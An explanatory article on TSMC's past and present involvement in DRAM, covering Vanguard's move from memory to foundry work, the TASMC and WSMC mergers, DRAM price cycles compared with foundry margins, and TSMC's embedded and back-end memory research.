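TSMC's charter barred it from selling its own DRAM but allowed it to own shares in companies that did. In the 1990s it was a main shareholder in Vanguard International Semiconductor, which designed and sold DRAM, and in 1999 it bought a stake in another DRAM maker, Acer Semiconductor. Both DRAM makers lost money on memory and became contract manufacturers. TSMC absorbed Acer Semiconductor in 2000, while Vanguard is still a separate business.

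### Vanguard's beginnings

Vanguard grew out of a research programme at the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which Taiwan's government had set up to develop technology for local industry. The programme, called the Sub-micron Process Technology Development Project, worked on chips with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. In December 1994 TSMC, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and other investors founded Vanguard to bring the work into production. TSMC's annual filing for 2003, *Form 20-F* (2004), describes the new company as "an integrated DRAM manufacturer" and dates its first volume production to 1995.

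TSMC supplied much of Vanguard's management as well as some of its money. Morris Chang, who had been president and then chairman of ITRI until 1994, chaired both companies. In May 1996, when TSMC held 23.5% of Vanguard's shares, TSMC's head of operations, F.C. Tseng, left to run Vanguard (TSMC, 1996). He returned two years later as TSMC's president. In January 1999 another senior TSMC manager, Rick Tsai, took over Vanguard from C.Y. Lu, who had led the ITRI project. Tsai became president of TSMC in 2001, the second in a row to have run a DRAM company.

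Chang still had high hopes for DRAM when he appointed Tsai. In TSMC's *Dr. Rick Tsai Named President of VIS* (1999), he said he believed Vanguard would get a new 64-megabit chip to market on time and grow into "a world-class DRAM and IDM company". (IDM stands for integrated device manufacturer.)

### Trouble with home-grown DRAM

Most Taiwanese DRAM makers of the 1990s licensed their technology from a foreign partner and gave the partner part of their production capacity in return. Lin writes in *The memory industry (3)* that this arrangement risked giving the partner control of the licensee. Vanguard, drawing on ITRI's research, tried to do without a foreign partner.

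Vanguard's independent DRAM development was not working by 1999. In Cadence's *Taiwan* (2009), a former employee of its American design office recalls that in the last months of that effort, Vanguard had four or five DRAM designs in production, each on a different manufacturing process, and could not get a good yield (the share of chips that work) from any of them. This is one person's recollection ten years later, and it puts TSMC's stake at 40%, well above the roughly 28% in TSMC's filings, so its figures are best treated as approximate.

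Vanguard's board gave up on the company's own technology in December 1999. The company laid off about a hundred engineers and designers in California and many more in Taiwan, and wrote off roughly $100 million. It then bought a 0.18-micron DRAM process from Mitsubishi, along with proven designs for 64-megabit and 128-megabit chips, and was running them in its fab by about mid-2000.

The board therefore first chose to make DRAM with better technology, and Vanguard later bought another generation of that technology from Mitsubishi. But in 2000 Vanguard also announced that it would become a foundry. It acquired TSMC's 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 micron logic processes and began taking orders that TSMC didn't have the capacity to fill. Mitsubishi's DRAM kept the fab busy while the logic business grew.

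The former employee gives the product mix for each year, and *Form 20-F* gives the capacity that Vanguard made available to TSMC:

| Year | Vanguard's product mix | Capacity open to TSMC at year-end (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Mostly DRAM | 22,000 |
| 2001 | 65% own DRAM, 35% foundry work | 23,000 |
| 2002 | About half logic, half memory | 28,000 |
| 2003 | Memory slightly under half | 40,200 |
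| 2004 | Memory about 15% | 25,000 (forecast) |

Vanguard's foundry work in 2001 included some DRAM for other companies. It had therefore begun to move from making its own chips to making its customers' chips before it stopped making memory.

### DRAM and foundry margins in 2003

By December 2003, Vanguard was using about two-thirds of its capacity for foundry work and a third for DRAM, according to CENS, which interviewed the company's president, Chien. CENS also gives a figure of 60% for foundry work, up from 50% in the first quarter. Vanguard's foundry work was earning a gross margin of 29%, about the same as at UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry. TSMC's gross margin for 2003 was 36.9%.

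CENS did not report a separate margin for DRAM, but it can be estimated from the other figures CENS gave. Vanguard's overall gross margin was −2.9% in the third quarter, and Chien expected 10% in the fourth. If foundry work brought in 60% of revenue at a margin of 29%, it would have added 17.4 percentage points to the overall margin, and DRAM's gross margin would have been about −51% in the third quarter. The same calculation gives about −19% for the fourth. If foundry work was only half of revenue, the estimates are −35% and −9%.

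These numbers are rough because a product's share of capacity can differ from its share of revenue, and the 29% may not have applied in both quarters. But all four are negative, so DRAM was very probably selling for less than it cost to make. Vanguard was running at 91% of capacity when Chien gave the interview, so an idle factory was not the cause.

By then, the company had accumulated operating losses of NT$10 billion (about $294 million). Chien also said Vanguard had been profitable every month since May, which is hard to reconcile with its gross loss in the third quarter. He may have been counting non-operating income, most of which came in that quarter.

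Staying in DRAM would also have required a much larger investment. Memory makers were moving from 8-inch (200-millimetre) wafers to 12-inch (300-millimetre) ones, which hold more than twice as many chips. DRAMeXchange's *DRAM makers' strategies on 200mm fabs* (2004) predicted that the older fabs would soon be unable to compete on cost in commodity DRAM. *Form 20-F* cites an estimate by the research firm IC Insights that an advanced 12-inch fab cost about $2.4 billion in 2002. Vanguard had no plans to build one. It intended to spend $58–88 million on expanding its 8-inch fab for foundry customers. A 12-inch fab would have cost roughly 27 to 41 times as much.

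### When Vanguard stopped making DRAM

In August 2004 Chien, by then also chairman, said Vanguard had started its last batch of DRAM at the end of July, Wu reports in *VIS starts last batch of DRAM, aims to be pure-play foundry*. He appears to have kept to his December 2003 plan to stop in the middle of 2004. A wafer usually spends several weeks in the fab, so the last DRAM chips probably came out around September. Some accounts date the end of Vanguard's DRAM production to February 2004, which is too early.

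TSMC had reduced its control over Vanguard the year before. Five TSMC managers left the board in May 2003, when Vanguard was preparing to compete for foundry orders in its own right, according to Namgyal's *Vanguard says farewell to DRAM, bids on foundry for survival*. Chang also stepped down as chairman. CENS wrote that TSMC had "cut its ties", but TSMC kept its shares. It had put another NT$767 million into Vanguard that January, bringing its holding to 28.10%, according to TSMC's *Announcement of the acquisition of VISC's Common Stock* (2003). It still held 28.11% in March 2004.

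The capacity in the table also suggests that the two companies stayed close. CENS put the fab's maximum at 45,000 wafers a month. If TSMC could use 40,200 of those at the end of 2003, fewer than 5,000 were left for DRAM and Vanguard's other customers. That is too few if a third of the fab was still making DRAM, unless Vanguard was offering TSMC space that the DRAM lines had yet to vacate.

Vanguard took on some memory work again in 2008, this time as a foundry. It now mainly makes chips on older processes. DIGITIMES reported in November 2026 that Vanguard expected its 8-inch fabs to be more than 90% full in the fourth quarter because AI data centres need power-control chips. TSMC is also sending it more work. In February, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Set to Shift 80% of 8-Inch Output to Affiliate VIS* (2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC would gradually hand over production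 of about four million 8-inch wafers a year.

In May 2026, TSMC (2026) said it would reduce its stake in Vanguard from 27.1% to about 19% so it could focus on "core business activities". Its spokesperson used nearly the same phrase six months later when asked about 3D DRAM. Vanguard had not sold its own DRAM for two decades when TSMC made the May statement, so TSMC doesn't use the phrase only for memory.

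### TI-Acer

Acer, Taiwan's largest PC maker, needed a lot of memory. It produced DRAM through TI-Acer, a joint venture with Texas Instruments, until its partner left the DRAM business in 1998. Acer then bought Texas Instruments' share of the venture and renamed it Acer Semiconductor. The business lost $150 million that year, and DRAM still made up 80% of its production in 1999, according to Tech Monitor.

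Acer decided to leave the memory business before TSMC became a shareholder. Tech Monitor later reported that Acer's founder, Stan Shih, took personal charge of the chip company after the buyout and announced that he would turn it into a foundry. In June 1999, TSMC agreed to buy 30% of the chip company for NT$5.47 billion, about $171 million, and promised to help with the conversion (TSMC, 1999). Acer kept the right to use part of the capacity. By August, TSMC had bought 32%, and the company became TSMC-Acer, or TASMC.

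TASMC did not stop making memory immediately. In November 1999 it planned to increase production from 30,000 to 43,000 wafers a month by the end of 2000, according to The Register's *TSMC-Acer to boost output by 40pc* (1999). Of these, 28,000 would be logic, 10,000 DRAM and 5,000 flash, so memory would still make up about a third of output. The following month TSMC (1999) announced that it would absorb TASMC, and said it had already re-engineered the plant into "a world-class pure foundry company". That claim is consistent with the November plan if the DRAM was for customers, as it had been at TSMC's own Fab IV. Alternatively, TSMC may have described the conversion as complete slightly too early.

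TSMC's use of the plant grew quickly. At the end of 1999 it was taking 10,000 wafers a month, about a third of the plant's November output. By July 2000, a week after the merger took effect, TSMC's customers were using 75% of the plant, according to TSMC (2000). TSMC did not report what the other quarter was making. Some of it may have been DRAM, in which case TSMC for a time owned a DRAM line it had not set up.

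### Worldwide Semiconductor

WSMC, which TSMC absorbed on the same day as Acer's company, was a foundry, not a DRAM company, though it may have made memory for some customers, as TSMC did. It opened in May 1996 and was the third-largest foundry in Taiwan. When TSMC and WSMC agreed to merge in January 2000, TSMC (2000) said WSMC had "fundamentally the same business scope as TSMC". Winbond, which makes DRAM, was WSMC's largest shareholder, with 13%.

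TSMC does not appear to have held a stake in WSMC before the merger. It paid with its own shares, one for every two of WSMC's. The Register (2000) valued the deal at about NT$17 billion, or $550 million. That is the figure TSMC gave for WSMC's paid-in capital, which is based on the face value of WSMC's shares, so it is not a reliable guide to what TSMC paid.

In May 2000, TSMC (2000) renamed the TASMC plant Fab 7 and the WSMC plant Fab 8. The table of fabs that Diefendorff reproduces gives their capacity that April, in 8-inch wafers:

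| Plant | Wafers a week | Approximate wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 7 (TASMC) | 7,300 | 31,600 |
| Fab 8 (WSMC) | 7,900 | 34,200 |
| Vanguard | 3,540 | 15,300 |

Vanguard's figure seems to cover only the capacity available to TSMC. Fabs 7 and 8 made up about a third of TSMC's 8-inch capacity, excluding affiliates such as Vanguard.

### Turning a DRAM fab into a logic fab

DRAM and logic fabs both need a clean room and machines that print patterns on wafers, etch them and deposit thin films. The buyer of a DRAM fab can keep most of this, which is the main reason to buy one. Joe D'Elia, an analyst at the research firm Dataquest, told The Register in 1999 that companies could add capacity faster in an existing plant than by building a new one.

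A DRAM fab converted to logic needs more machines for wiring and has less use for those that built the DRAM capacitors. TSMC's 0.18-micron logic process had six layers of metal wiring, whereas its DRAM process at Fab IV had two. For every extra layer, the fab has to deposit insulation, cut channels or holes in it, add metal and flatten the surface.

The new owner also has to install a complete logic process, which is the exact sequence of several hundred steps and the settings for each machine. Engineers then run test wafers and adjust the settings until the transistors match those from the other fabs. Customers design their chips around the speed and power use of a particular transistor, so a chip that works when made in one fab may fail if another fab's transistors are slightly different. Vanguard got its first logic processes from TSMC, so it avoided the kind of development that had gone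 badly in DRAM.

Under TSMC's rules, production on a new process could start only if test chips survived 168 hours of trials and the fab had no more than 0.12 defects per square centimetre for each critical layer. A mature process had between an eighth and a quarter as many defects.

Much of this work is needed whenever a fab adopts another company's process, even if the fab never made memory. WSMC was already a foundry, but by July 2000 TSMC had re-engineered only half of WSMC's plant, Fab 8, for TSMC's processes. The former DRAM plant, which TSMC had managed for a year, was further along.

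A DRAM maker that becomes a foundry also has to learn to run many customers' designs at once, instead of filling a fab with a few of its own, and to help each customer prepare its designs for production. By July 2000, Fabs 7 and 8 were serving about 40 TSMC customers.

The capacity of Fab 7, the converted DRAM plant, fell from 44,000 wafers a month at the end of 2000 to 11,800 at the end of 2003, when its most advanced process was 0.35 microns. Over the same period, Fab 8's capacity grew from 48,000 to 63,500 wafers a month, and its most advanced process had reached 0.15 microns by the end of 2003. TSMC gave no reason for shrinking Fab 7, but the chip industry had slumped in 2001, when TSMC used only 51% of its capacity, and an older plant was an obvious place to cut.

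### Did TSMC want capacity, or to leave memory?

TSMC bought TASMC and WSMC because it needed capacity, which is the reason *Form 20-F* gives for both purchases. TSMC and UMC were already turning orders away before the earthquake of September 1999 disrupted production, according to the Taipei Times. In the first quarter of 2000, TSMC ran its fabs at 113% of their rated capacity. The two mergers added 700,000 wafers to its capacity for that year, more than two-fifths of the total increase. If TSMC had mainly wanted to get out of memory, it would have had no reason to buy TASMC, a DRAM maker, or WSMC, which was not one.

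There is also little sign that TSMC had a general plan in 1999 to take its affiliates out of memory. Chang was promoting Vanguard as a DRAM company that January. In June, when he announced the investment in Acer's company, he said that TSMC and Vanguard would supply Acer with foundry services and "certain related IC commodities", which for a PC maker very likely included DRAM. Vanguard then paid for Mitsubishi's technology and kept making DRAM for more than four years.

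Vanguard's eventual exit from DRAM was still deliberate. By 2003 its management could compare a foundry business earning 29%, with demand rising, to a DRAM business in the same building that was probably losing money on every wafer. The shortage of foundry capacity made leaving DRAM much easier because Vanguard could use the fab for foundry orders. Its losses and the cost of a 12-inch fab might have forced it out of DRAM anyway, but without those orders it would have had to close the factory.

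According to *Form 20-F*, TSMC had for years limited its own memory manufacturing to "a designated percentage of total sales revenue", and this had protected it from steep falls in memory prices. The filing does not give the percentage or the date the limit began. Such a limit allows a foundry to accept a contract like Fujitsu's without coming to depend on it. It did not cover Vanguard, however, and as a shareholder TSMC had to include part of Vanguard's losses in its own results.

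## Why is making DRAM a different business from contract logic manufacturing?

DRAM makers and foundries both spend billions on fabs years before they know how much they will sell. They differ mainly in how they sell. A DRAM maker sells interchangeable chips at the market price, which can rise or fall several-fold within a year. A foundry negotiates prices with customers who have designed their chips around its process. This usually gives the foundry steadier profits, but in 2026 memory makers were earning so much that TSMC's chairman said he envied them.

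### The DRAM price cycle

The cycle starts with a shortage. Demand for computers or servers rises faster than DRAM makers expected, and they can't quickly increase output because their fabs already run day and night. Buyers who need memory to ship their own products bid against one another, which is how DRAM prices could rise several-fold by late 2026 while shipments barely grew.

High prices then pay for new fabs. Each company decides for itself, knowing it will probably lose market share to those that build if it holds back. It also has to guess demand years ahead. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in an interview quoted in *美光訪問 (#MU interview)*, on the investment blog unclestocknotes, that the building alone takes several years. Micron then equips the empty clean room according to its latest view of the market. A maker can therefore slow down partway, but its rivals are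 watching the same market and tend to speed up and slow down at the same time.

When the new fabs open, supply can overtake demand. A maker with unsold chips can find buyers by charging slightly less than its rivals, because customers lose almost nothing by switching. The rivals then have to match the lower price or hold unsold chips themselves.

Makers are slow to cut production at this point because most of their costs are fixed. They have already paid for the building and machines, and they must pay most of their engineers whether or not the line runs. Stopping saves only the variable costs, such as silicon, chemicals and some of the electricity. As long as the price more than covers those, each extra wafer reduces the loss, so the fab keeps running and the glut continues. Makers also keep moving to processes that fit more bits on a wafer, so supply can grow even if nobody opens another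 fab.

The glut ends once low prices have led people to use more memory and the makers have postponed enough investment. By then there may be too little capacity for the next rise in demand, and the cycle starts again.

The 1996 price collapse followed this pattern. The price of a 16-megabit chip fell from about 5,000 yen to less than 1,000 in eight months. By then the big makers were losing at least 200 yen on every chip but kept making them. Fujitsu had signed its contract for extra capacity at TSMC while prices were falling.

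The slump followed a boom in PC sales around the launch of Windows 95. Samsung leapt ahead during the slump while Japanese makers lost ground, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Larger and faster DRAM; radical change in the DRAM business*. Hitachi and NEC later combined their DRAM businesses as Elpida, which Micron eventually bought. Repeated slumps are a large part of why three companies now dominate the market.

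### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a DRAM fab running at full capacity has fixed costs of $3,000 a wafer and variable costs of $1,000, for a total of $4,000. Its gross margin is the price minus $4,000, divided by the price. If the fab stops, it saves the $1,000 but still bears the $3,000.

| Price of a wafer's chips | Result if the fab runs | Result if it stands idle | Gross margin when running |
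|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | $20,000 profit | $3,000 loss | 83% |
| $6,000 | $2,000 profit | $3,000 loss | 33% |
| $4,000 | break-even | $3,000 loss | 0% |
| $3,000 | $1,000 loss | $3,000 loss | −33% |
| $1,000 | $3,000 loss | $3,000 loss | −300% |

At a price of $3,000 per wafer, the maker loses $1,000 on each one, but it would lose three times as much by stopping. At any price between $1,000 and $4,000, it loses money but would lose more by stopping. If the price rises fourfold, from $6,000 to $24,000, the profit rises tenfold because the wafer still costs the same to make.

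The example leaves out a large maker's effect on prices. When a company with a third of the market produces more, it lowers the price of everything else it sells, so it may cut production well before the price falls to $1,000. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all cut production in 2023, but too late to avoid heavy losses. Micron's gross margin for that financial year was negative. Having only three large makers may soften the cycle, but it hasn't ended it.

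### How a foundry sells its capacity

TSMC also has high fixed costs, so they can't be the only cause of the DRAM cycle. According to LSEG's transcript of the July call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC raised its 2026 budget for new plant and equipment to $60–64 billion. It can also be left with idle capacity, as in 2001, when it used only about half of what it had.

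A foundry can't easily fill an empty fab by undercutting a rival. A customer designs its chip around one foundry's process, so moving it elsewhere means redoing much of the layout, then making and checking test chips. This can take a year or more, and a small discount won't cover the cost. The foundry and the customer therefore negotiate a price for a particular process, usually with several years of business in mind.

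TSMC also learns about demand earlier than a seller of standard chips would. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said on the July call that a new technology takes more than five years to develop and bring to high-volume production. During that time, TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. These plans can still be wrong, but TSMC knows which products its new fabs are for.

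Having many customers spreads TSMC's risk, though less than it once did. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and smartphones another 22%. If spending on AI fell sharply, TSMC would suffer along with the memory makers.

Price falls in the 1990s roughly illustrate the difference. The price of DRAM fell 80% in 1996, while TSMC's average price per wafer fell by less than a quarter in 1997, a bad year for foundries.

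According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Integrated Circuits*, chip design began to separate from manufacturing in logic in the late 1990s, as chips took on more functions and design skill became more important. An independent designer has much less to decide in DRAM, because the standard fixes most of what the chip does. Makers compete mainly on how small and cheaply they can make the cell, and develop the cell and the manufacturing process together. This is probably why DRAM foundry work, such as TSMC's for Fujitsu, has remained unusual.

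### Why can't a logic line switch to DRAM?

TSMC can move some of its capacity between generations of logic. Wei said in July that the company was converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. Converting a logic line to DRAM would be much harder, even though both use many of the same machines.

The capacitor is the most obvious obstacle. Its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to the area of its plates and the dielectric constant of the insulator between them, and inversely proportional to the insulator's thickness. As cells shrink, the capacitor has less room on the chip's surface, so the maker has to gain plate area by building up or down. In the 1990s NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Mitsubishi stacked the capacitor above the transistor, while Toshiba put it in a trench in the silicon. NEC also roughened the plates with tiny hemispherical grains to increase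 their surface area.

DRAM makers now build the stacked capacitor as a very tall, narrow cylinder. They etch billions of nearly identical deep holes and line each with conducting and insulating films only a few nanometres thick. An ordinary logic process has no such step, so TSMC would need additional machines and the experience to get a good yield from them.

DRAM also needs a transistor that leaks far less than a fast logic transistor. Suppose a cell's capacitor has a capacitance of 10 femtofarads, a realistic order of magnitude, and the stored bit corresponds to half a volt. The charge is then 5 femtocoulombs (a femtocoulomb is 10⁻¹⁵ coulombs). A fast logic transistor can easily leak a nanoamp when off, which would drain half the charge in 2.5 microseconds. The cell has to keep its bit for about 32 milliseconds between refreshes, nearly 13,000 times as long.

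DRAM makers reduce the leakage by giving the cell transistor a longer current path, buried in the silicon to save space, and a higher switching voltage. These changes make the transistor slower. Logic designers usually accept some leakage in return for speed.

Heat causes another conflict. In stacked DRAM, manufacturers build the capacitors after the transistors, and some of the capacitor films need long periods at several hundred degrees Celsius. Fast logic transistors depend on thin layers and precisely placed impurities, which too much heat can shift or degrade. Copper wiring generally can't withstand much more than 400 degrees, so the hottest steps have to come before it. Engineers therefore can't add a standard capacitor to a finished logic process without affecting the parts already made.

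The difference in wiring between DRAM and logic chips has also grown since TSMC converted Acer's DRAM plant to logic. A modern DRAM chip needs only about four layers of metal, compared with 15 or more in an advanced processor, so much of a logic line's wiring equipment would sit idle if the line made DRAM.

TSMC would also need a competitive DRAM cell design, and the established makers hold many of the relevant patents. Vanguard failed with its own DRAM technology in the 1990s despite having a working fab and ITRI's research, which shows how expensive developing a design can be.

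### Wei's remarks in June 2026

When asked at TSMC's annual shareholders' meeting on 4 June 2026 whether the company could raise its prices, Wei said he would "like to do that", but not as abruptly as some memory companies had, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices*. The Taiwanese magazine 理財周刊 reports that he also said the rise in memory prices could not last, then insisted he wasn't criticising anyone.

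Wei was more specific with reporters afterwards, telling them, "I envy their 80% gross margins, but I would never do that." The fullest account, *魏哲家：羨慕記憶體廠毛利率80％太甜了 台積電不會突然漲價* (洪, 2026), reports that he called an 80% margin "too sweet" and unrealistic, and said customers trusted TSMC not to quadruple its prices suddenly. He hoped TSMC's chairman would be able to say the same in 10, 20 or 30 years.

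Wei also said that customers find it painful to leave TSMC and talk to TSMC before looking for a second supplier. This helps explain the policy. A customer halfway through a design can't go elsewhere, so TSMC could charge it much more for a while. But the customer would remember this when choosing a foundry for its next chip, and might pay to develop a rival such as Samsung or Intel. A DRAM maker has less of this trust to lose, because its customers expect to pay the market price.

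TSMC's finance chief took the same position in a BBC interview a few days later. He didn't rule out price increases to cover inflation, but he did rule out sudden "fourfold, fivefold" ones (Constantin, 2026, *TSMC does not rule out price rises*). In July, Wei again rejected the idea that TSMC should take windfall margins (Chen, 2026, *C.C. Wei on EMIB, memory envy*).

TSMC's prices may be rising too. 快科技 repeated an unconfirmed supply-chain report that TSMC would raise its 3-nanometre prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026 and by another 5–10% in 2027, for a total increase of at most about 27%. By comparison, DRAM prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Miami Herald's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals*.

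### The margins compared

TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to results announced on 15 October (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). It was 67.7% in the second quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to larger shipments of 2-nanometre chips, which are less profitable early in production. TSMC had forecast 65–67% in July, so it predicted its margin three months ahead to within a point or two.

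The 80% figure for memory is much less precise. Wei was speaking casually, and Taiwan's Central News Agency attributed the figure to only some memory makers. It also dates from June, while TSMC's 66.4% is for July to September. Still, memory was plainly ahead. TechNews, a Taiwanese site, reported on the day of the meeting that Samsung and SK hynix had each earned more than TSMC in a single quarter.

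The reverse was true in 2003, when foundry work was the profitable half of Vanguard's business. The gap is also wider when prices are compared with costs. A company with an 80% gross margin sells its chips for five times what they cost to make, while TSMC sells its output for about three times the cost. To reach 80% through prices alone, TSMC would have to raise them by about 68%.

Memory makers could lose their lead in gross margin just as easily. If their costs stayed the same, a 40% fall in prices would reduce an 80% margin to TSMC's level. An 80% fall, like the one in 1996, would eliminate their gross profit.

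### A reason to enter, or a sign of the peak?

The argument for entering the DRAM business is that AI has changed the cycle. Mehrotra said Micron could meet only about half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand. Makers are also signing more long-term contracts before they expand. unclestocknotes argues that in earlier booms they built fabs first and looked for customers afterwards, while many of the new fabs already have buyers. By mid-2026, Micron had 16 long-term contracts, backed by about $22 billion of financial commitments. Some contracts in the industry include prepayments and minimum prices, which would protect a maker in a glut.

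TSMC had about $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, so it could afford to enter the memory business. With its manufacturing skill, it would also have good reason to do so if memory stayed anywhere near as profitable as it was in 2026.

However, the contracts offer less protection than they may appear to. Micron's $22 billion in commitments is little more than half of its $39.8 billion in DRAM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The commitments may be deposits and guarantees that secure larger purchases, so the comparison is rough, but they clearly don't ensure years of revenue at current prices. Customers also tend to ask for easier terms when the market price falls far below the contract price.

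Others see the profits as a warning, because they encourage everyone to build capacity. In October 2025 Winbond's chairman, Arthur Chiao, said he did not believe this was a "super cycle" and expected supply and demand to balance within two to three years (NewMaxx, 2025, *Winbond chairman says memory supply-demand will rebalance in 2-3 years*). That would be between late 2027 and late 2028, which fits TrendForce's forecast that contract prices could start to fall in early 2028. Winbond benefits from the shortage, so Chiao had little reason to downplay it.

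Investors have had doubts too. Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026) reports that Micron's shares fell 15.5% in the first two days of July, and shares of Sandisk, which makes flash memory, fell 23.3%. But Sandisk was still up about 3,700% over twelve months, so the sharp drop isn't good evidence that the peak has passed.

For TSMC, the date of the peak matters less than how long it would take to start production. If 3D DRAM took the five years Wei gives for a new logic technology, a project begun in November 2026 would reach high volume at the end of 2031. TSMC would have to base its decision on memory prices in the 2030s, which are hard to predict from an 80% margin in 2026.

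An established maker is in a better position than a newcomer that opens after a boom, because it enters the slump with the boom's earnings. In the invented example, one year at $24,000 a wafer earns enough to cover twenty years of losses at $3,000. Real companies also have to pay for research and new fabs, so their reserves wouldn't last nearly that long, but the earnings from a good boom can keep a memory maker going through a long slump.

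TSMC's customers already want more logic chips than it can make, and producing DRAM would take engineers and clean rooms away from that work, which earns 66% with far less risk. On these numbers, memory's 2026 profits are a poor reason for TSMC to start selling it at market prices. Making DRAM under contract could be more attractive, but only if the customer agreed to pay for the capacity even when DRAM was cheaper elsewhere.

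## What memory work has TSMC done since the 1990s?

TSMC kept developing memory after it stopped making commodity DRAM, but mainly to go inside its customers' logic chips. It also mounts finished HBM stacks beside AI processors and makes the base dies for some of those stacks. In 2017 it studied buying Toshiba's flash memory business and decided against it.

### Embedded DRAM

In November 1999, TSMC began to offer DRAM as a component of logic chips. It may still have been making DRAM for Fujitsu at the time. A customer could include a block of 1 to 64 megabits in a chip made on TSMC's 0.25-micron process. TSMC named one customer, Silicon Magic, which supplied memory for "information appliances", then a term for internet devices simpler than a PC.

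Each cell had one transistor and a stacked capacitor, as in many ordinary DRAM chips. TSMC added two metal layers to the usual DRAM structure so the memory could connect to the logic around it. Each cell took up 0.78 square microns, so the cells of a 1-megabit block covered less than one square millimetre, while those of a 64-megabit block would have covered about 52 square millimetres, a large part of most chips.

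Customers wanted embedded DRAM partly for speed. A separate DRAM chip communicates through a few dozen pins, and sending signals across a circuit board takes time and energy. When the memory is on the same chip as the logic, the designer can run hundreds of wires straight to it. Customers could also choose how much memory to include, so a device that needed only 8 megabits didn't have to use a standard 64-megabit chip.

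The disadvantage was a more expensive wafer, because a fab has to carry out the capacitor steps on the whole wafer even if memory fills only a tenth of each chip. The fab also has to keep the heat of those steps from damaging the logic transistors. TSMC said it had done so, and that the logic performed just as it did on the ordinary 0.25-micron process.

TSMC kept developing embedded DRAM until at least 2007, when it announced a working customer chip at 65 nanometres. A year later it said a 40-nanometre version would follow. It is less clear when TSMC stopped offering embedded DRAM. When an analyst asked about embedded memory in April 2017, C.C. Wei, then co-chief executive, talked about flash and two newer types, MRAM and RRAM, but not DRAM, according to TSMC's *Q1 FY2017 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2017). He wasn't giving a full list, but embedded DRAM was probably a minor product by then,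 if TSMC still offered it at all.

### 1T-SRAM

In October 1999, a month before it launched embedded DRAM, TSMC (1999) reported that it had made a 2-megabit block of 1T-SRAM on its standard 0.25-micron logic process. It was trying to get some of the benefit of embedded DRAM without the extra manufacturing steps. MoSys, an American company, owned the design and licensed it to chip designers.

Despite the name, 1T-SRAM is a form of DRAM, with one transistor (the "1T") and one capacitor per bit. On a standard logic process, the capacitor lies flat and uses the same thin insulating layer as the transistors, so it holds less charge and takes up more room than one made on a dedicated DRAM process.

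MoSys compensated by dividing the memory into many small banks. The wires in each bank are short, so even a small charge changes their voltage enough for an amplifier to detect. While the processor uses one bank, the control circuit refreshes others. If the processor keeps using the same bank, a small SRAM cache handles those requests until the refresh is done. The rest of the chip never has to wait for a refresh, so designers can treat the block like SRAM.

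MoSys said a designer could fit three times as much 1T-SRAM as ordinary six-transistor SRAM in the same area, and use much less power. That made it attractive for chips that needed only a few megabits of memory, too little to justify the more expensive embedded DRAM process.

### Memory in the wiring layers

TSMC is now experimenting with DRAM cells built into a logic chip's metal wiring. The transistors sit in the silicon at the bottom of the chip, and the fab adds the wiring above them layer by layer in a later stage called the back end of line (BEOL). Memory in the wiring takes up no silicon, so a designer can place it directly above the processor's logic.

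The likely motive is that SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. The area of TSMC's densest SRAM cell has stayed at about 0.021 square microns since 5-nanometre production began in 2020, according to 凤凰网's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026). TSMC reportedly plans to shrink it to below 0.017 square microns on its A14 process, due in 2028. That would fit only about 24% more bits into the same area after eight years. At 0.021 square microns per bit, the cells of a 16-gigabit SRAM alone would cover about 360 square millimetres, several times the area of a whole 16-gigabit DRAM chip.

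TSMC has put other kinds of memory in a chip's wiring before. In 2020 it presented a 32-megabit MRAM, which stores bits as directions of magnetisation, on a 22-nanometre process. According to SemiWiki's *32Mb Embedded STT-MRAM in ULL 22nm CMOS Achieves 10ns Read Speed*, it needed two to five extra masks, the stencils for patterning each layer, whereas embedded flash needed at least twelve. MRAM keeps its data without power, so it suits storing programs and settings. TSMC is still working on MRAM. In August 2026, Dexter reported in *TSMC и ученые из США создали сверхэкономичную память SOT-MRAM* that TSMC had developed a low-power version with American researchers, mainly for AI systems.

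Each cell of the new memory has one transistor and one capacitor, and 快科技 describes the whole cell as sitting in the wiring. The transistor is the difficult part because good silicon transistors require high temperatures that the fab can no longer use once it reaches the wiring. Some metal oxides make usable transistors at lower temperatures and also leak very little, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Oxides Bring Low Leakage Transistors To Leading-Edge Memories* gives as their appeal for memory.

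快科技 does not name the transistor material, but an oxide is a reasonable guess because TSMC has published research on oxide memories. In 2024 it demonstrated one with a cell of 0.009 square microns, using steps compatible with the wiring layers. TSMC has also worked with Stanford University on "gain cells", described in Compound Semiconductor's *Researchers make novel low‑refresh energy gain cell memory*. In a gain cell, one transistor places a charge on the gate of a second, and the chip reads the bit by checking whether the second transistor conducts. Reading the bit therefore doesn't destroy it, whereas reading ordinary DRAM does.

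快科技 gives these figures for an experimental sample of the one-transistor, one-capacitor memory:

- an operating voltage of 0.75 volts
- data retention of more than 128 milliseconds
- a read or write cycle of less than 8 nanoseconds
- endurance of more than 100 trillion cycles

The article does not name the conference paper or other source behind its figures, so they are less certain than TSMC's published measurements. Its headline also misleadingly gives the new memory a cell area of 0.017 square microns, which the article explains is the size of the planned A14 SRAM cell.

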